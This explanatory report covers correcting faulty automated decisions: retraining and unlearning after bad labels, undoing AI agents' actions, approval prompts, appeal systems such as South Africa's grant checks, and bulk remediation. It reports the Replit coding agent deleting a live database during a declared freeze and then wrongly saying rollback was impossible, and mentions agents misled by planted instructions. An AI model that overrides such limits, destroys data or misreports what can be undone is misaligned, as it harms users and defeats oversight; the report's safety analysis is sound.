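OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a smaller but persistent fault, its models' habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors, which became noticeable with GPT-5.1. The company had trained its models to adopt an optional "Nerdy" personality, and the reward for doing so also favoured answers that mentioned these creatures. That personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit also spread to answers given without that personality.

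OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had started training GPT-5.5 before it found the cause, and that model's training examples included many mentions of goblins. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 had, and OpenAI had to add a written instruction to its coding tool to suppress them. The case shows that retiring the feature where a fault began may not remove the fault from the next model. It doesn't isolate the effect of the training examples, because the old reward may also have influenced GPT-5.5 before OpenAI removed it.

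### Retraining without the bad records

The obvious remedy is to remove the false records and retrain the model, but finding them all is difficult. Suppose the agency identifies 80% of its 280 false records, or 224, and misses the other 56.

| What the agency does | Double-payment claims in the files | Share listed as ineligible |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the files alone | 500 | 56% |
| Deletes the 224 claims | 276 | 20% |
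| Corrects the 224 labels | 500 | 11% |
| Corrects all 280 labels | 500 | 0% |

About 4% of all claims in the files are listed as ineligible, so deleting four-fifths of the false entries would still leave double payments looking about five times as suspicious as the average claim. Correcting the labels works better than deleting the claims, because the corrected claims become evidence that double payments are innocent.

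Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, found the same problem in image classifiers. In one experiment, they added a small white pattern to some training pictures and gave them all the same wrong label. In another, they swapped the labels of half the pictures in two similar classes, such as cats and dogs. In most experiments, the bad pictures made up only 1% of the training data. Retraining failed to remove the damage even when the researchers had identified and left out 80% of the bad pictures.

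Another method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, removed the effect of the white pattern when the researchers had identified only 10% of the altered pictures. But it lowered the model's general accuracy and failed completely on the swapped labels, which are closer to the agency's problem.

The agency should use the false entries it has found to search for others like them. If the first 20 all involve two payments on one date, a clerk can look up every claim with that pattern, including those nobody has complained about. This depends on somebody recognising the pattern, which is much harder with pictures from the web.

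### Approximate unlearning

Retraining a very large model can be so expensive that developers instead try to remove the influence of some records from the existing model, which is called machine unlearning. Exact unlearning gives the same result as retraining without those records, while approximate unlearning is faster but less precise.

*Forget or Fine-tune?* (Santana and Cordeiro, 2026) compared five approximate methods for repairing image classifiers after someone has identified the wrong labels. One dataset contained 310,009 pictures of food, about 20% of them mislabelled. A model trained on all of them was right 71.3% of the time. Retraining without the pictures identified as mislabelled raised this to 74.2% and took 422 minutes. A simpler method gave those pictures random labels and briefly continued training the existing model, which destroyed the false associations. It reached 73.1%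 in 41 minutes.

These food results come from a single run of each method. Santana and Cordeiro also found, using other pictures with errors scattered at random, that accuracy rose steadily as they removed more of the bad labels. They measured accuracy over all pictures, whereas Goel and colleagues, whose result sounds less hopeful, measured it on the affected kind. If the agency found only some of its false entries, overall accuracy could improve while people with double payments remained under suspicion.

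Removing bad records can even make a model worse. In another of Santana and Cordeiro's tests, 60% of the training pictures belonged to none of the model's categories and had arbitrary labels. Retraining without them lowered accuracy from 95.1% to 91.0%, apparently because the model had learned something useful about images from the mislabelled pictures.

The agency probably doesn't need approximate unlearning. A model trained on 100,000 claim forms should be quick to retrain, and finding the false entries will take far longer. The method is more useful to a company whose training runs last for weeks.

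### Checking that a model has forgotten

How thoroughly the agency must remove the influence of old records from a model depends on the purpose. To repair an error, the agency needs a model that treats double payments correctly, and it can test this on audited claims. Some trace of the old records may remain without doing harm. If a person has a right to have their data removed, a remaining trace matters even if every prediction is right, and it is harder to find than a wrong prediction.

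*Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, distinguishes checks on a model's behaviour from checks on its internal numbers. Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026) developed a behavioural check in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*. In each run, they chose a random half of a set of candidate records, trained a model on data that included them, and then applied an unlearning method to remove them. They then used the finished model to guess which records they had chosen. If the guesses are right much more often than chance, the records still influence the model.

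They used the number of correct guesses to calculate a minimum value for ε, which measures how far the unlearned model can differ from one that never had the records. In its simplest form, a guarantee of ε = 0.1 means that no result is more than *e*^0.1, or about 1.11, times as likely with one model as with the other. At ε = 80, this limit is more than 10^34, so the guarantee is worthless.

On one set of images, methods without a mathematical guarantee mostly did badly. Continuing to train on the remaining records left ε at 81.5 or more. The highest ε, at least 142.5, came from a method whose guarantee covers only models with a bowl-shaped error function, which neural networks don't have. Results also depended on the data. Training a model to do worse on the unwanted records, then training it further on the rest, gave an ε of 79.5 on the images but only 0.17 on text from Shakespeare.

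Methods whose guarantees did apply passed the audit, but this is only limited evidence that they left no trace, because one of them also scored about zero when the researchers set its guarantee as loosely as ε = 100,000. The audit can expose a trace but can't prove that there is none. It also takes a lot of computation, since each method without an applicable guarantee needed 60 rounds of training and unlearning. A developer could reasonably run it once to test a method, but not for every deletion request.

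A dishonest provider can defeat checks that look only at a model's answers. In *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026) showed that models could pass such checks even though their internal processing of the data had not changed. For language models, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) reports that none of eleven existing methods could make the model forget the data, preserve its performance, hide whose data had been removed and give the requester verifiable evidence of deletion at the same time. When the law requires removal and the model is small, retraining from a documented set of files is safer.

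### Orders to delete models

A regulator can order a model's owner to delete it, which avoids the question of what the model still retains. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has done this to companies that misused people's data. Pixel Envy's *In Three Cases, the FTC Has Demanded Deletion of Algorithms* quotes an article in the news site Protocol that counted three such cases. In *Destruction Emerges as a Powerful Enforcement Measure for AI*, Feigelson, Gesser and colleagues took one of these decisions as a sign that regulators would be willing to order a model's deletion.

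Deleting the model also takes away what the company gained from the data, which deleting only the original files would not do. But deletion is an imprecise way to correct errors, and a company can reproduce the old model's faults by training a new model on its decisions. An effective order would therefore also have to cover the records of those decisions and any versions of the model stored for a rollback.

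The FTC may be losing interest in this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes FTC commissioner Mark Meador, who said in March 2026 that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". The agency has also begun to reopen old cases. In December 2025 it set aside a 2024 order against Rytr, an AI writing assistant that could produce false product reviews (Bloomberg Law, *FTC Vacates Order Limiting AI Tool for Holding Back Innovation*, 2025).

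The Rytr order banned a service and did not require the company to delete a model. But according to Inside Privacy's *FTC Sets Aside Rytr Final Order*, the Trump administration used its July 2025 AI Action Plan to tell the FTC to review all its final orders and, where appropriate, change or cancel those that unduly burden AI innovation. That review could also affect the deletion orders, although a company that has already destroyed a model would gain little from a cancellation.

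## Undoing actions that have already taken effect

After an organisation restores or deletes a model, somebody still has to deal with the letters and suspensions the model has already caused. AI agents add to this work because they can edit records, spend money and write to people within a single task. How much an organisation can repair depends on the kind of action, and designers can often work this out before the agent starts.

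### Four classes of action

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts agents' actions into four classes. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing outside the agent. A reversible action, such as creating a file, has an exact inverse, in this case deleting the file. A compensable action, such as buying a ticket, has no exact inverse, but a further action, such as cancelling the ticket for a fee, can produce an acceptable result. An irreversible action, such as deleting the only copy of some data, cannot be remedied with reasonable effort or expense.

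Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI agent to collect overpaid benefits. A claimant owes £240 and has agreed to repay £20 a month, but the agent misreads the agreement and collects the full £240 at once.

| The agent's step | Class | Compensating action | What it leaves behind | Where a person should approve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the repayment agreement | Changes nothing | None needed | An entry in the access log | Nowhere |
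| Changes the debt record from "£20 a month" to "paid in full" | Reversible | Write back the old entry from the backup | An entry in the change log | Nowhere, if the backup exists before the change |
| Charges £240 to his card | Compensable | Refund £240 | Days without the money, and perhaps an overdraft fee | Before the charge |
| Emails him that he owes nothing more | Compensable | Send a correction | The first email, and anything he did after reading it | Before the charge, on the same screen |
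| Deletes the backup of the old record | Irreversible | None | No reliable copy of the old entry | Before the deletion |

An action's class does not measure how much harm it does. The agency can refund the £240, but by then the claimant may have missed his rent, whereas perhaps nobody will ever need the backup.

Zhai and colleagues list a settled payment as irreversible, while the table calls the card charge compensable because the agency received the £240 and can send it back. If the agent had paid £240 into a stranger's account, getting it back would depend on the stranger.

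### The saga pattern

A database can usually treat a group of changes as one transaction, which takes effect completely or not at all. To do this, it may lock the records involved until the transaction ends, which is impractical when the work takes hours or involves several companies. In 1987, the computer scientists Hector Garcia-Molina and Kenneth Salem proposed dividing such work into a series of short transactions, which they called a saga. Each step takes effect at once, and the designer pairs it with a compensating action. If a saga fails after its third step, the system runs

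T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

where T₁ is the first step and C₁ is the action that compensates for it. A saga does not promise to restore the exact starting point, because other people can see and use the result of a step before the system compensates for it.

Suppose a check stops the agency's agent after it sends the email but before it deletes the backup. The software then sends a correction, refunds the card and restores the debt record, in that order. If it restored the record first, the nightly collection program could take another £20 from the claimant while the agency still had his £240.

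If the agent had already deleted the backup in the fifth step, the software could not exactly restore the record changed in the second. Designers should therefore put irreversible steps last, after a check on the earlier ones. They should also expect some compensating actions to fail. For example, a refund may fail if the claimant's card has expired, and a person will then need a list of what the software has and has not undone.

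Sometimes only part of a task needs undoing. Zhai and colleagues tested a method for agents whose users change their requests partway through a task. It goes back to just before the earliest compensable or irreversible action that conflicts with the new request, and keeps the work done before that. Across 1,008 runs with simulated tools, the method produced results about as good as starting again and discarded about a fifteenth as many completed steps.

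### How an action changes class

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration. A complete record of the earlier state must exist, whoever carries out the repair must already have the authority to write that state back, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change.

The agent's edit to the debt record could meet all three conditions at 2 p.m. At 3 p.m., a caseworker adds the claimant's new address to the same record, so restoring the whole old record would erase the address. At 6 p.m., a mailing program reads "paid in full" and sends the claimant a letter confirming payment. Restoring the record cannot recall the letter, so the edit is now only compensable, although the edit itself has not changed.

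Waghmare and Sufi tested ways to undo an agent's edits to small text files that a second writer had since changed. Restoring the saved copy brought back the original text but erased the second writer's work. A more careful method compared the original, the agent's version and the current version, then removed only the agent's change. This worked when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits were left for someone to resolve.

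In one database test, removing a table that the agent had created also removed a row somebody had since added to it. The database then looked as it had before the agent acted, so a before-and-after comparison would have indicated a successful repair despite the lost row. The agency should therefore check for later changes before it restores anything.

Designers can also make actions easier to undo. If the software holds each email for ten minutes, a person can cancel it before the claimant sees it. If it keeps a deleted backup in storage for 30 days, a person can restore it during that time.

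Even careful people disagree about an action's class, because so much depends on context. Waghmare and Sufi listed 536 tools that agents can use, rated 203 of them as able to change or disclose something, and put 115 of those in the class that is hardest to undo. When Sufi later reviewed 148 of the ratings with AI assistance, he kept 75 and raised 67. The differences partly reflected assumptions about who might observe an effect and who could repair it, so an agency should record those assumptions beside each rating.

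### Restoring the agent's memory

Zhai and colleagues distinguish the agent's context (the instructions, conversation and results it is working from) from the state of the outside world. Software can always cut the context back to an earlier point, but this does not reverse the agent's effects on the outside world, such as a charge to someone's card.

Restoring an agent to an earlier state can even cause a second charge, according to *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between sessions. After the restore, the agent writes its request again in slightly different words, and the outside service treats it as new. The agent can also regain a permission it has already used up.

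To prevent this, software outside the agent's memory has to record each external action and return the recorded result when the agent tries to repeat it. A unique reference for each charge can also help, because a payment company can then ignore a second request with the same reference. But the reference has to be built from details of the task, such as the claimant's number and the month, because if the agent made up a new one after each restore, the duplicate would go through.

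Few researchers have worked on undoing agents' actions. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 dealt with retrieving stored information, but only 27 (6%) offered any rollback mechanism. Those 27 cover reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task and reversing an external effect such as a payment, so Ding and colleagues think the number for external effects alone is almost certainly lower. They selected research papers, so the figure does not show how many commercial agents can undo their actions.

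### What current systems can undo

Rollback is easiest where one program controls everything the agent can change. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves the agent's context and working files each time the agent makes a decision. If the agent gets stuck, it can choose an earlier point, and the system restores the context and files from that point and adds a summary of the failed attempt. The researchers tested the system on 82 engineering tasks with two models. Both models completed more tasks with it than when they carried on, started again with notes, or had another program review each action for safety.

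AgentRewind cannot undo requests to outside services. It avoids repeating actions from before the restored point by reading their results from a log. But if an agent went back to a point before a card charge, its own summary would be its only indication that the charge had already happened.

*STRATUS* (Chen, Pan and colleagues, 2025) applies rollback to agents that repair cloud services. Before each repair attempt, which is limited to 20 commands, the system records the current state and a severity score based on alerts, broken service guarantees and lost capacity. If the score is higher afterwards, an undo program reverses the commands, starting with the last. In one example, a faulty update raises the score from 15 to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

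STRATUS is designed to refuse any command that cannot be undone, or to replace it with one that can. For example, it moves a file to a backup volume instead of deleting it. On two sets of test problems, it repaired at least 1.5 times as many failures as earlier agents, and Chen and colleagues credit much of this to the ability to undo and retry.

Returning the score to 15 does not undo the minutes of worse service that customers already had. If a repair corrupted customer records without setting off an alert, the score would not rise and STRATUS would keep the change. The guarantee assumes that the undo is exact and that no other agent is changing the system at the same time. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that perfect undo remains difficult where application data or outside services are involved.

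*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) applies the saga pattern to agents that use outside services. RAC logs every tool call. If a step fails, RAC retries it, then looks for an alternative tool, and finally runs the compensating actions in reverse order. To cancel a flight, for instance, it uses the confirmation number from the original booking. It identifies the compensating action for each tool from the tools' descriptions or the developer's definitions, and otherwise queries a language model.

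On complex problems, RAC did at least 1.5 to 8 times better on both time and the amount of text processed than methods that use a language model to plan recovery. These figures don't measure how completely it removed the side effects. RAC also treats a tool as having no side effects if it cannot find a compensating action for it. Perera and colleagues call this a simplifying assumption, but it is dangerous, and less safe than STRATUS's default, because the actions with no known remedy include the irreversible ones.

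A system can also look for a way to undo an action before allowing it. In *POLAR*, Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026) have experts write down how each tool's effects can be reversed. Their program then searches for a series of steps that would undo the proposed action, scores the series by its weakest step and refuses the action if the score is below 0.80. Finding such a series does not prove that it would work.

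Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service tasks, and average task scores rose in only 8 of 18 combinations of model and type of business. A small model's score on airline tasks rose from 0.35 to 0.46, but a stronger model's score on retail tasks fell from 0.38 to 0.17. These scores do not measure how much harm POLAR prevented. Still, a program that refuses irreversible actions will fail a customer who wants one. Asking a person seems better, but Kang and colleagues give comparative results only for the version that refuses.

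### The Replit deletion

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's AI coding agent. By his account, he had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the contents of the application's live database, which held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

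When Lemkin asked about recovering the data, the agent answered that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent but it could not change anything.

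A language model can produce a confident answer about backups without checking whether they exist. If Lemkin had believed this one, he might have abandoned recoverable data. Wrongly reporting a working backup would be worse, because it could persuade someone to approve a permanent deletion. Information about whether an action can be undone should therefore come from the storage system's records and from staff who regularly test the backups by restoring a sample of the data, never from the system that acts. RAC has a similar weakness, because it uses a language model to supply missing compensating actions.

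The freeze failed because it was only an instruction. Without permission to write to the live database, the agent could not have deleted the records, however it interpreted Lemkin's message.

Other coding agents have failed during routine work. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) cites a study by Al Hasan and Biswas that examined 16,586 issues and confirmed 547 safety failures by coding agents. The researchers rated 326 of these failures high or critical in severity. More than 65% of the failures happened while the agent was fixing bugs or setting up software.

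### When to ask for approval

An approval prompt is useful only if it comes before the harm and the person reads it. If the agency's agent asked for approval at each of its five steps, staff would soon approve without reading. They would be more likely to read a single prompt at the end, but by then the agent would have charged the card and deleted the backup.

An approval prompt can also come too early. At the start of the task, a supervisor might approve the plan "collect the agreed repayment", which is correct. The mistake appears only after the agent has read the agreement and filled in £240, so the supervisor needs to see the final amount just before the charge.

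Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs and showed how the choice of rule affects the number of prompts. They counted the prompts in 1,209 ordinary tasks, and checked whether each rule would have triggered a prompt before the harmful action in 29 runs where planted instructions had misled the agent.

| When the software asks | Prompts in 1,209 ordinary tasks | Harmful actions it would have asked about |
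|---|---|---|
| Before high-severity actions only | 1,087 | 9 of 29 |
| Before every action that changes something | 1,895 | 18 of 29 |
| According to the action's class and what the agent has already read | 1,904 | 29 of 29 |

The third rule found 11 more harmful actions than the second, with only nine more prompts. It found all 11 because it treated a web request as a possible leak once the agent had read other data. Fetching a web page usually changes nothing, but the request can send private information to whoever runs the site, and nobody can take that back. The gain may not carry over to agents that face other kinds of attack.

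Under the third rule, the software would still prompt a person about 1.6 times per task, so they would see their fiftieth prompt after about 32 tasks. By their fiftieth prompt, the testers in Anthropic's experiment were approving almost every dangerous command. The replay shows when the software would have prompted someone, but not how many harmful actions a person would have stopped, because nobody answered the prompts.

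*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that each tool call needs its own authorisation, in place of broad permission at the start. Software can do most of this authorisation without a person. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) lists six responses besides allowing or refusing an action: pause it, escalate it to a person, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it or roll it back. At the invented agency, the payment software could limit each charge to the monthly amount in the agreement, which would have stopped the £240 charge without a prompt.

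If the backup is kept in storage for 30 days instead of deleted, the task needs only one prompt, before the card charge. The prompt should show "£240 today" beside the agreement's "£20 a month" line, and include the text of the email. If nobody answers, the agent should wait, because the debt can be collected tomorrow. The agency can test whether staff read the prompt by planting tasks with mismatched amounts on a test account.

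## Giving affected people a way to challenge a decision

The claimant who loses £240 to a misread repayment agreement will probably notice the mistake before the agency does. The cleaner knows that her employer paid two months' wages on one date, and the agency doesn't. A challenge process lets them use that knowledge to contest the decision. The process has several steps, and a failure at any one can make the others useless.

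### The steps of a challenge

The agency first needs to notify the cleaner that it has suspended her payments and that a model picked out her claim, and to explain how she can object. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations that followed a workshop of US officials, technology companies and researchers, adds that the notice should state what people must present to contest the decision. It also recommends that governments tell the public before adopting such a system, so that people can challenge its design before it harms many of them.

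The notice must give reasons specific enough to dispute. The cleaner has nothing specific to answer if she is told only "Your claim does not match our records" or given a score of 0.81. If the notice reads "Your employer reported £1,400 for March, but you declared £700" (invented amounts), she can reply that the £1,400 covered two months.

She then needs a copy of the payroll report, and the agency needs to know how its model used it. Landau and colleagues recommend that a system be able to reproduce a decision when someone challenges it, which requires a record of the model version and its inputs. If the agency had retrained its model since the suspension and kept no such record, nobody could explain the original flag. Reproducing the decision shows only how it was made, not whether it was right, since the same model will score the same misleading report at 0.81 every time.

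The cleaner must therefore be able to submit new evidence, such as a payslip that states the pay period. A different reviewer should consider it, and should have the authority to restore her payments and enough time to phone the employer.

Both sides also need deadlines. Two weeks to appeal may be too short for someone who has to get a payslip from a former employer. The agency should face a consequence for missing its deadline, such as having to resume payments if it has not answered within 14 days. Otherwise, only the claimant is harmed by a delay.

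### What happens meanwhile, and who must prove what

Whether a decision takes effect during a challenge can matter as much as the steps of the challenge itself. Suppose 20% of the agency's 1,680 wrongly suspended claimants and 4% of the 2,700 rightly suspended ones appeal. Each appeal takes eight weeks, and the benefit is £100 a week. If payments stop during appeals, 336 eligible people go without a total of £268,800 for up to eight weeks. If payments continue, the agency pays £86,400 to 108 ineligible people and can try to recover it.

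Continued payment also gives ineligible people a reason to appeal. If all 2,700 appealed, the agency would pay them £2.16 million during the eight weeks. It could limit this cost by deciding appeals faster, or by continuing payments only where stopping them would remove a household's main income.

US law makes a similar distinction. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court required a hearing before a state stopped someone's welfare payments. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because those benefits did not depend on financial need.

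The other choice is who must prove what. If the cleaner's employer has gone out of business and she has lost her payslip, the only evidence may be the payroll report and her word. With so little evidence, whichever side has to prove its case about her eligibility will lose. Under a fair division, each side would provide the information it can most easily obtain. The cleaner would explain what was wrong with the report, and the agency, which can demand records from employers, would have to establish which months the money covered.

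### Legal rights to reasons and review

European and UK law guarantee some of these steps.

| Provision | What the person can get | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15 | A copy of their data; for solely automated decisions, also "meaningful information about the logic involved" | Whenever an organisation uses their data, with some exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22(3) | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a way to contest the decision | Solely automated decisions that rest on a contract or on consent |
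| UK GDPR, Article 22C | Information about the decision, a chance to make representations, human intervention, and a way to contest the decision | Significant decisions that are solely automated |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Decisions based on the output of most listed high-risk systems, if they significantly affect the person in a way that person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights |

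The legal right to challenge an automated decision has large gaps. If legislation authorises an EU benefits agency to automate its decisions, Article 22(3) does not apply, and claimants depend on whatever safeguards that legislation contains. The GDPR normally gives an organisation one month to respond to a request, which it can extend by two more. But neither Article 22(3) nor Article 22C suspends the decision in the meantime or sets the burden of proof.

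Both provisions also exclude decisions with meaningful human involvement. If the agency's reviewer properly considers the cleaner's file and still gets it wrong, the cleaner has no rights under them and must use the ordinary appeal in benefits law. Article 86 would cover her case, because it applies even where a person made the final decision, but it gives her only an explanation. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU has postponed the duties for those in the listed fields to 2 December 2027, so people may be unable to rely on it before then.

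The EU's Court of Justice clarified what an explanation must contain in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025 (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The court held that Article 15 of the GDPR entitles the person to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation is enough.

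The court suggested that it might be enough to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result. The cleaner, for example, might be told that her score would have been below the 0.75 threshold if the payroll report had shown £700 for March. That would direct her to the figure she needs to dispute, but she would still have to work out for herself that the agency had misunderstood it.

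A company cannot refuse an explanation just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right and decides how much to disclose. The court therefore rejected a national rule that generally denied access whenever it would endanger a business secret. The compromise is reasonable, but few people will start legal proceedings over a €10 phone contract.

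### South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant

A right of appeal can exist for years without giving people a realistic way to correct a mistake. South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month to about 8.5 million people with incomes below R624 a month (Damons, 2026, *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant*). Each month, the social security agency, SASSA, automatically checks applicants against bank accounts and government databases. These checks use matching rules, and the errors that followed did not depend on machine learning.

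The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged the grant's rules in court. Judge Leonard Twala (2025), in *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, found that the bank check treated every deposit as income, whatever it was for. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley gives the examples of a temporary loan and money received for somebody else in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The databases also still listed people as taxpayers, students or insured workers when they no longer were. The government argued that applicants should keep these records up to date, which Twala called absurd because the records belong to the government.

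Rejected applicants had 90 days to appeal to an independent tribunal, but only online, and they could not submit evidence they had left out of the original application. The online application had no way to upload extra documents, so someone whom SASSA had rejected because of a loan could never show the tribunal the loan agreement.

In January 2025, Twala declared both automated checks invalid and ruled that only regular payments counted as income. He ordered SASSA to accept applications at its offices. He also deleted the word "not" from the rule on evidence, so people could submit new information on appeal. The government had already conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. But the order kept appeals online-only, so someone without a phone could apply at an office but not appeal there.

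The government took the case to the Supreme Court of Appeal, which heard it on 25 August 2026. As Damons reports, counsel for SASSA and the social development department acknowledged that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said those people could appeal and have the information corrected. He argued that having staff handle about 15 million people's cases would cause "administrative paralysis". One judge asked why SASSA's offices could not help people too poor to buy a cellphone.

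The concern about volume is serious, but it doesn't justify relying on appeals to fix a known fault. Twala had already noted that applicants would face a long delay between application and appeal. The National Treasury estimated that the changes the campaigners wanted could cost R93 billion to R139 billion a year. That range depends on how far the grant and its income limit rise, so it can't be used to estimate the cost of a better appeal process.

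The court had not ruled by late November 2026, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*. Sowetan's *Why government is challenging ruling on ‘exclusionary’ SRD grant* (2026) explains that the High Court's orders do not change the grant system while the appeal continues.

### Why appeals measure error badly

The George Herald (2024) reported that South African officials approved roughly 112,000 grant appeals in the previous financial year, out of about 10 million. If both figures cover the same period, about 1.1% of appeals succeeded. John Mokoele, the department's director of social assistance appeals, attributed this to thorough data checks. He told The Citizen that most appellants now realised that "even appealing may not yield positive results".

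A low success rate could mean that the first decisions were right, or that the appeals repeated their mistakes. The second explanation has strong support here, because the rules barred the evidence most likely to expose a mistake. In court, the campaigners cited a 2021 research report which suggested that the checks falsely rejected 35% of eligible people, a rough estimate that the court did not adopt as a finding. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal as state challenges historic judgment* (Roberts, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the campaigners were citing a database error rate of 33% and an appeal rejection rate of 99%.

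Other benefit systems have very different results. In Northern Ireland, 54.7% of social security appeals with an oral hearing succeeded in 2024–25, according to Law Centre NI's *A Breakdown of the Social Security Appeal Statistics 2024-25* (2025). This figure is not specific to automated decisions, and it doesn't show that more than half of all decisions were wrong, because people who go to a hearing are not a random sample of claimants.

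Appeals can be misleading. If 20% of the invented agency's 1,680 wrongly suspended claimants appeal and 90% of those appeals succeed, the agency corrects 302 decisions and leaves 1,378 wrong suspensions in place. The table shows the results for different numbers of appeals and levels of review quality, assuming that ineligible people always lose their appeals.

| Invented agency, per year | Eligible people who appeal | Ineligible people who appeal | Successful appeals | As a share of appeals | As a share of suspensions |
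|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 336 | 108 | 302 | 68% | 6.9% |
| More ineligible people appeal | 336 | 270 | 302 | 50% | 6.9% |
| A longer form deters three-quarters of appellants | 84 | 27 | 76 | 68% | 1.7% |
| Reviewers repeat the original check, and only 5% of eligible appellants win | 336 | 108 | 17 | 4% | 0.4% |

In every row, 38% of the agency's suspensions are wrong, but the fewest appeals succeed where the review is worst. A manager who saw successful appeals fall from 6.9% to 1.7% of suspensions might think the model had improved, when the agency had only made its form longer.

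The agency should therefore estimate its error rate from random audits and use appeal figures to check the appeal process. For that check, it needs to know how many people could have appealed as well as how many did. Scottish law requires ministers to report both numbers for appeals to the social security tribunal, according to the Scottish Government's annual progress report, *Social Security (Scotland) Act 2018*. The agency's auditors could also ask wrongly suspended people why they did not appeal, to find out whether the letter, the deadline or the form put them off.

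### From one successful appeal to similar cases

Appeals are much more useful for discovering kinds of error than for counting errors. The agency could learn from the cleaner's appeal about double payroll payments, which nobody had considered when building the model. Landau and colleagues recommend that agencies monitor the number and nature of challenges, since a high rate may point to a flaw in the system.

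At the invented agency, reviewers wrongly confirmed 280 flags caused by double payments. If 56 of those claimants appealed and 50 won, the agency could treat the 50 successful appeals as unrelated mistakes and leave the other 230 suspensions in place. To avoid this, the person who decides an appeal should record what caused the error, which document revealed it and which model version scored the claim. A clerk can then search for other suspensions with the same cause and examine a sample of them.

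After the first successful appeal, the agency should search for other cases with the same payment pattern, since this takes little time. If a sample of those cases contains the same mistake, the agency should stop suspending people on that ground and review the rest. It should also search when it concedes a case before a hearing. Otherwise, staff could keep a fault off the record by quickly paying everyone who complained about it.

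The agency should also correct the label in the file of everyone who wins an appeal before it next retrains the model.

### Whether challenges burden the wrong people

The strongest reason to keep individual challenges is that some facts are known only to the person affected. For example, an audit or search may not reveal that a deposit in someone's account was a loan from their sister. People are also owed an answer about their own case, even when the system makes few errors.

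Challenging a decision takes time, confidence and documents, and a wrongful suspension can leave someone without enough of any of them. Landau and colleagues point out that low-income people find it especially hard to contest benefit cuts. Many cannot afford a lawyer, free legal services have little capacity, and appeals take time away from work or caring for relatives. In South Africa, the online system shut out some of the people the grant was meant for, and they faced the same obstacle when appealing because the appeal was also online.

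For *Understanding Decision Subjects' Needs and Perceptions Towards Contestable AI Systems*, Yurrita Semperena (2025) interviewed people about a hypothetical system for detecting illegal holiday rentals. Their ability to contest a decision depended on other people, including frontline officials and third parties, so a process designed for someone acting alone would fail many of them. In a separate online experiment, she found that explanations and a way to appeal made people see a decision process as fairer. Perceived fairness matters, but it doesn't show that appeals correct mistakes, and an agency could gain public trust from an appeal process that hardly anybody manages to use.

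The agency can make appealing easier by accepting appeals by phone and in person, letting an advice worker act for the claimant, and getting payroll records itself. HMRC's suspensions without warning show why the agency should also ask for evidence before it stops payments. If these changes raised the share of wrongly suspended claimants who appeal from 20% to 40%, the agency would correct 605 decisions instead of 302.

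Better review at the start would help more people. If the agency raised its reviewers' catch rate from 44% to 70%, it would prevent 780 wrong suspensions without requiring any action from claimants. That might take hour-long reviews and 4,500 more staff hours a year, so the agency would be doing work that appeals would otherwise shift to claimants.

When the agency decides whether its error rate is acceptable, it should therefore count all 1,680 wrong suspensions, including those it expects to correct on appeal. Even with twice as many appeals, 1,075 of them would stand unless the agency itself looked for the people affected.

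## Correcting past decisions in bulk

Remediation means finding and correcting every decision that a fault affected, including those that nobody challenged. At the invented agency, 50 of the 280 people wrongly suspended over double payments have won appeals. The agency has to search its own files to help the other 230.

### The steps of a remediation

| Step | What the agency does about double payments | What can go wrong |
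|---|---|---|
| Define the fault | Writes a rule that a clerk or computer can apply: the payroll report covered more than one pay period, and the agency read it as one month's income | A rule about "two payments on one date" misses people whose employer paid both months in one sum |
| Find every affected decision | Uses lineage to list the decisions of every model version that read payroll reports this way | Staff search only the current version's decisions |
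| Halt enforcement | Lifts the suspensions and stops collecting any related debts | An outside debt collector keeps demanding money because nobody told the firm |
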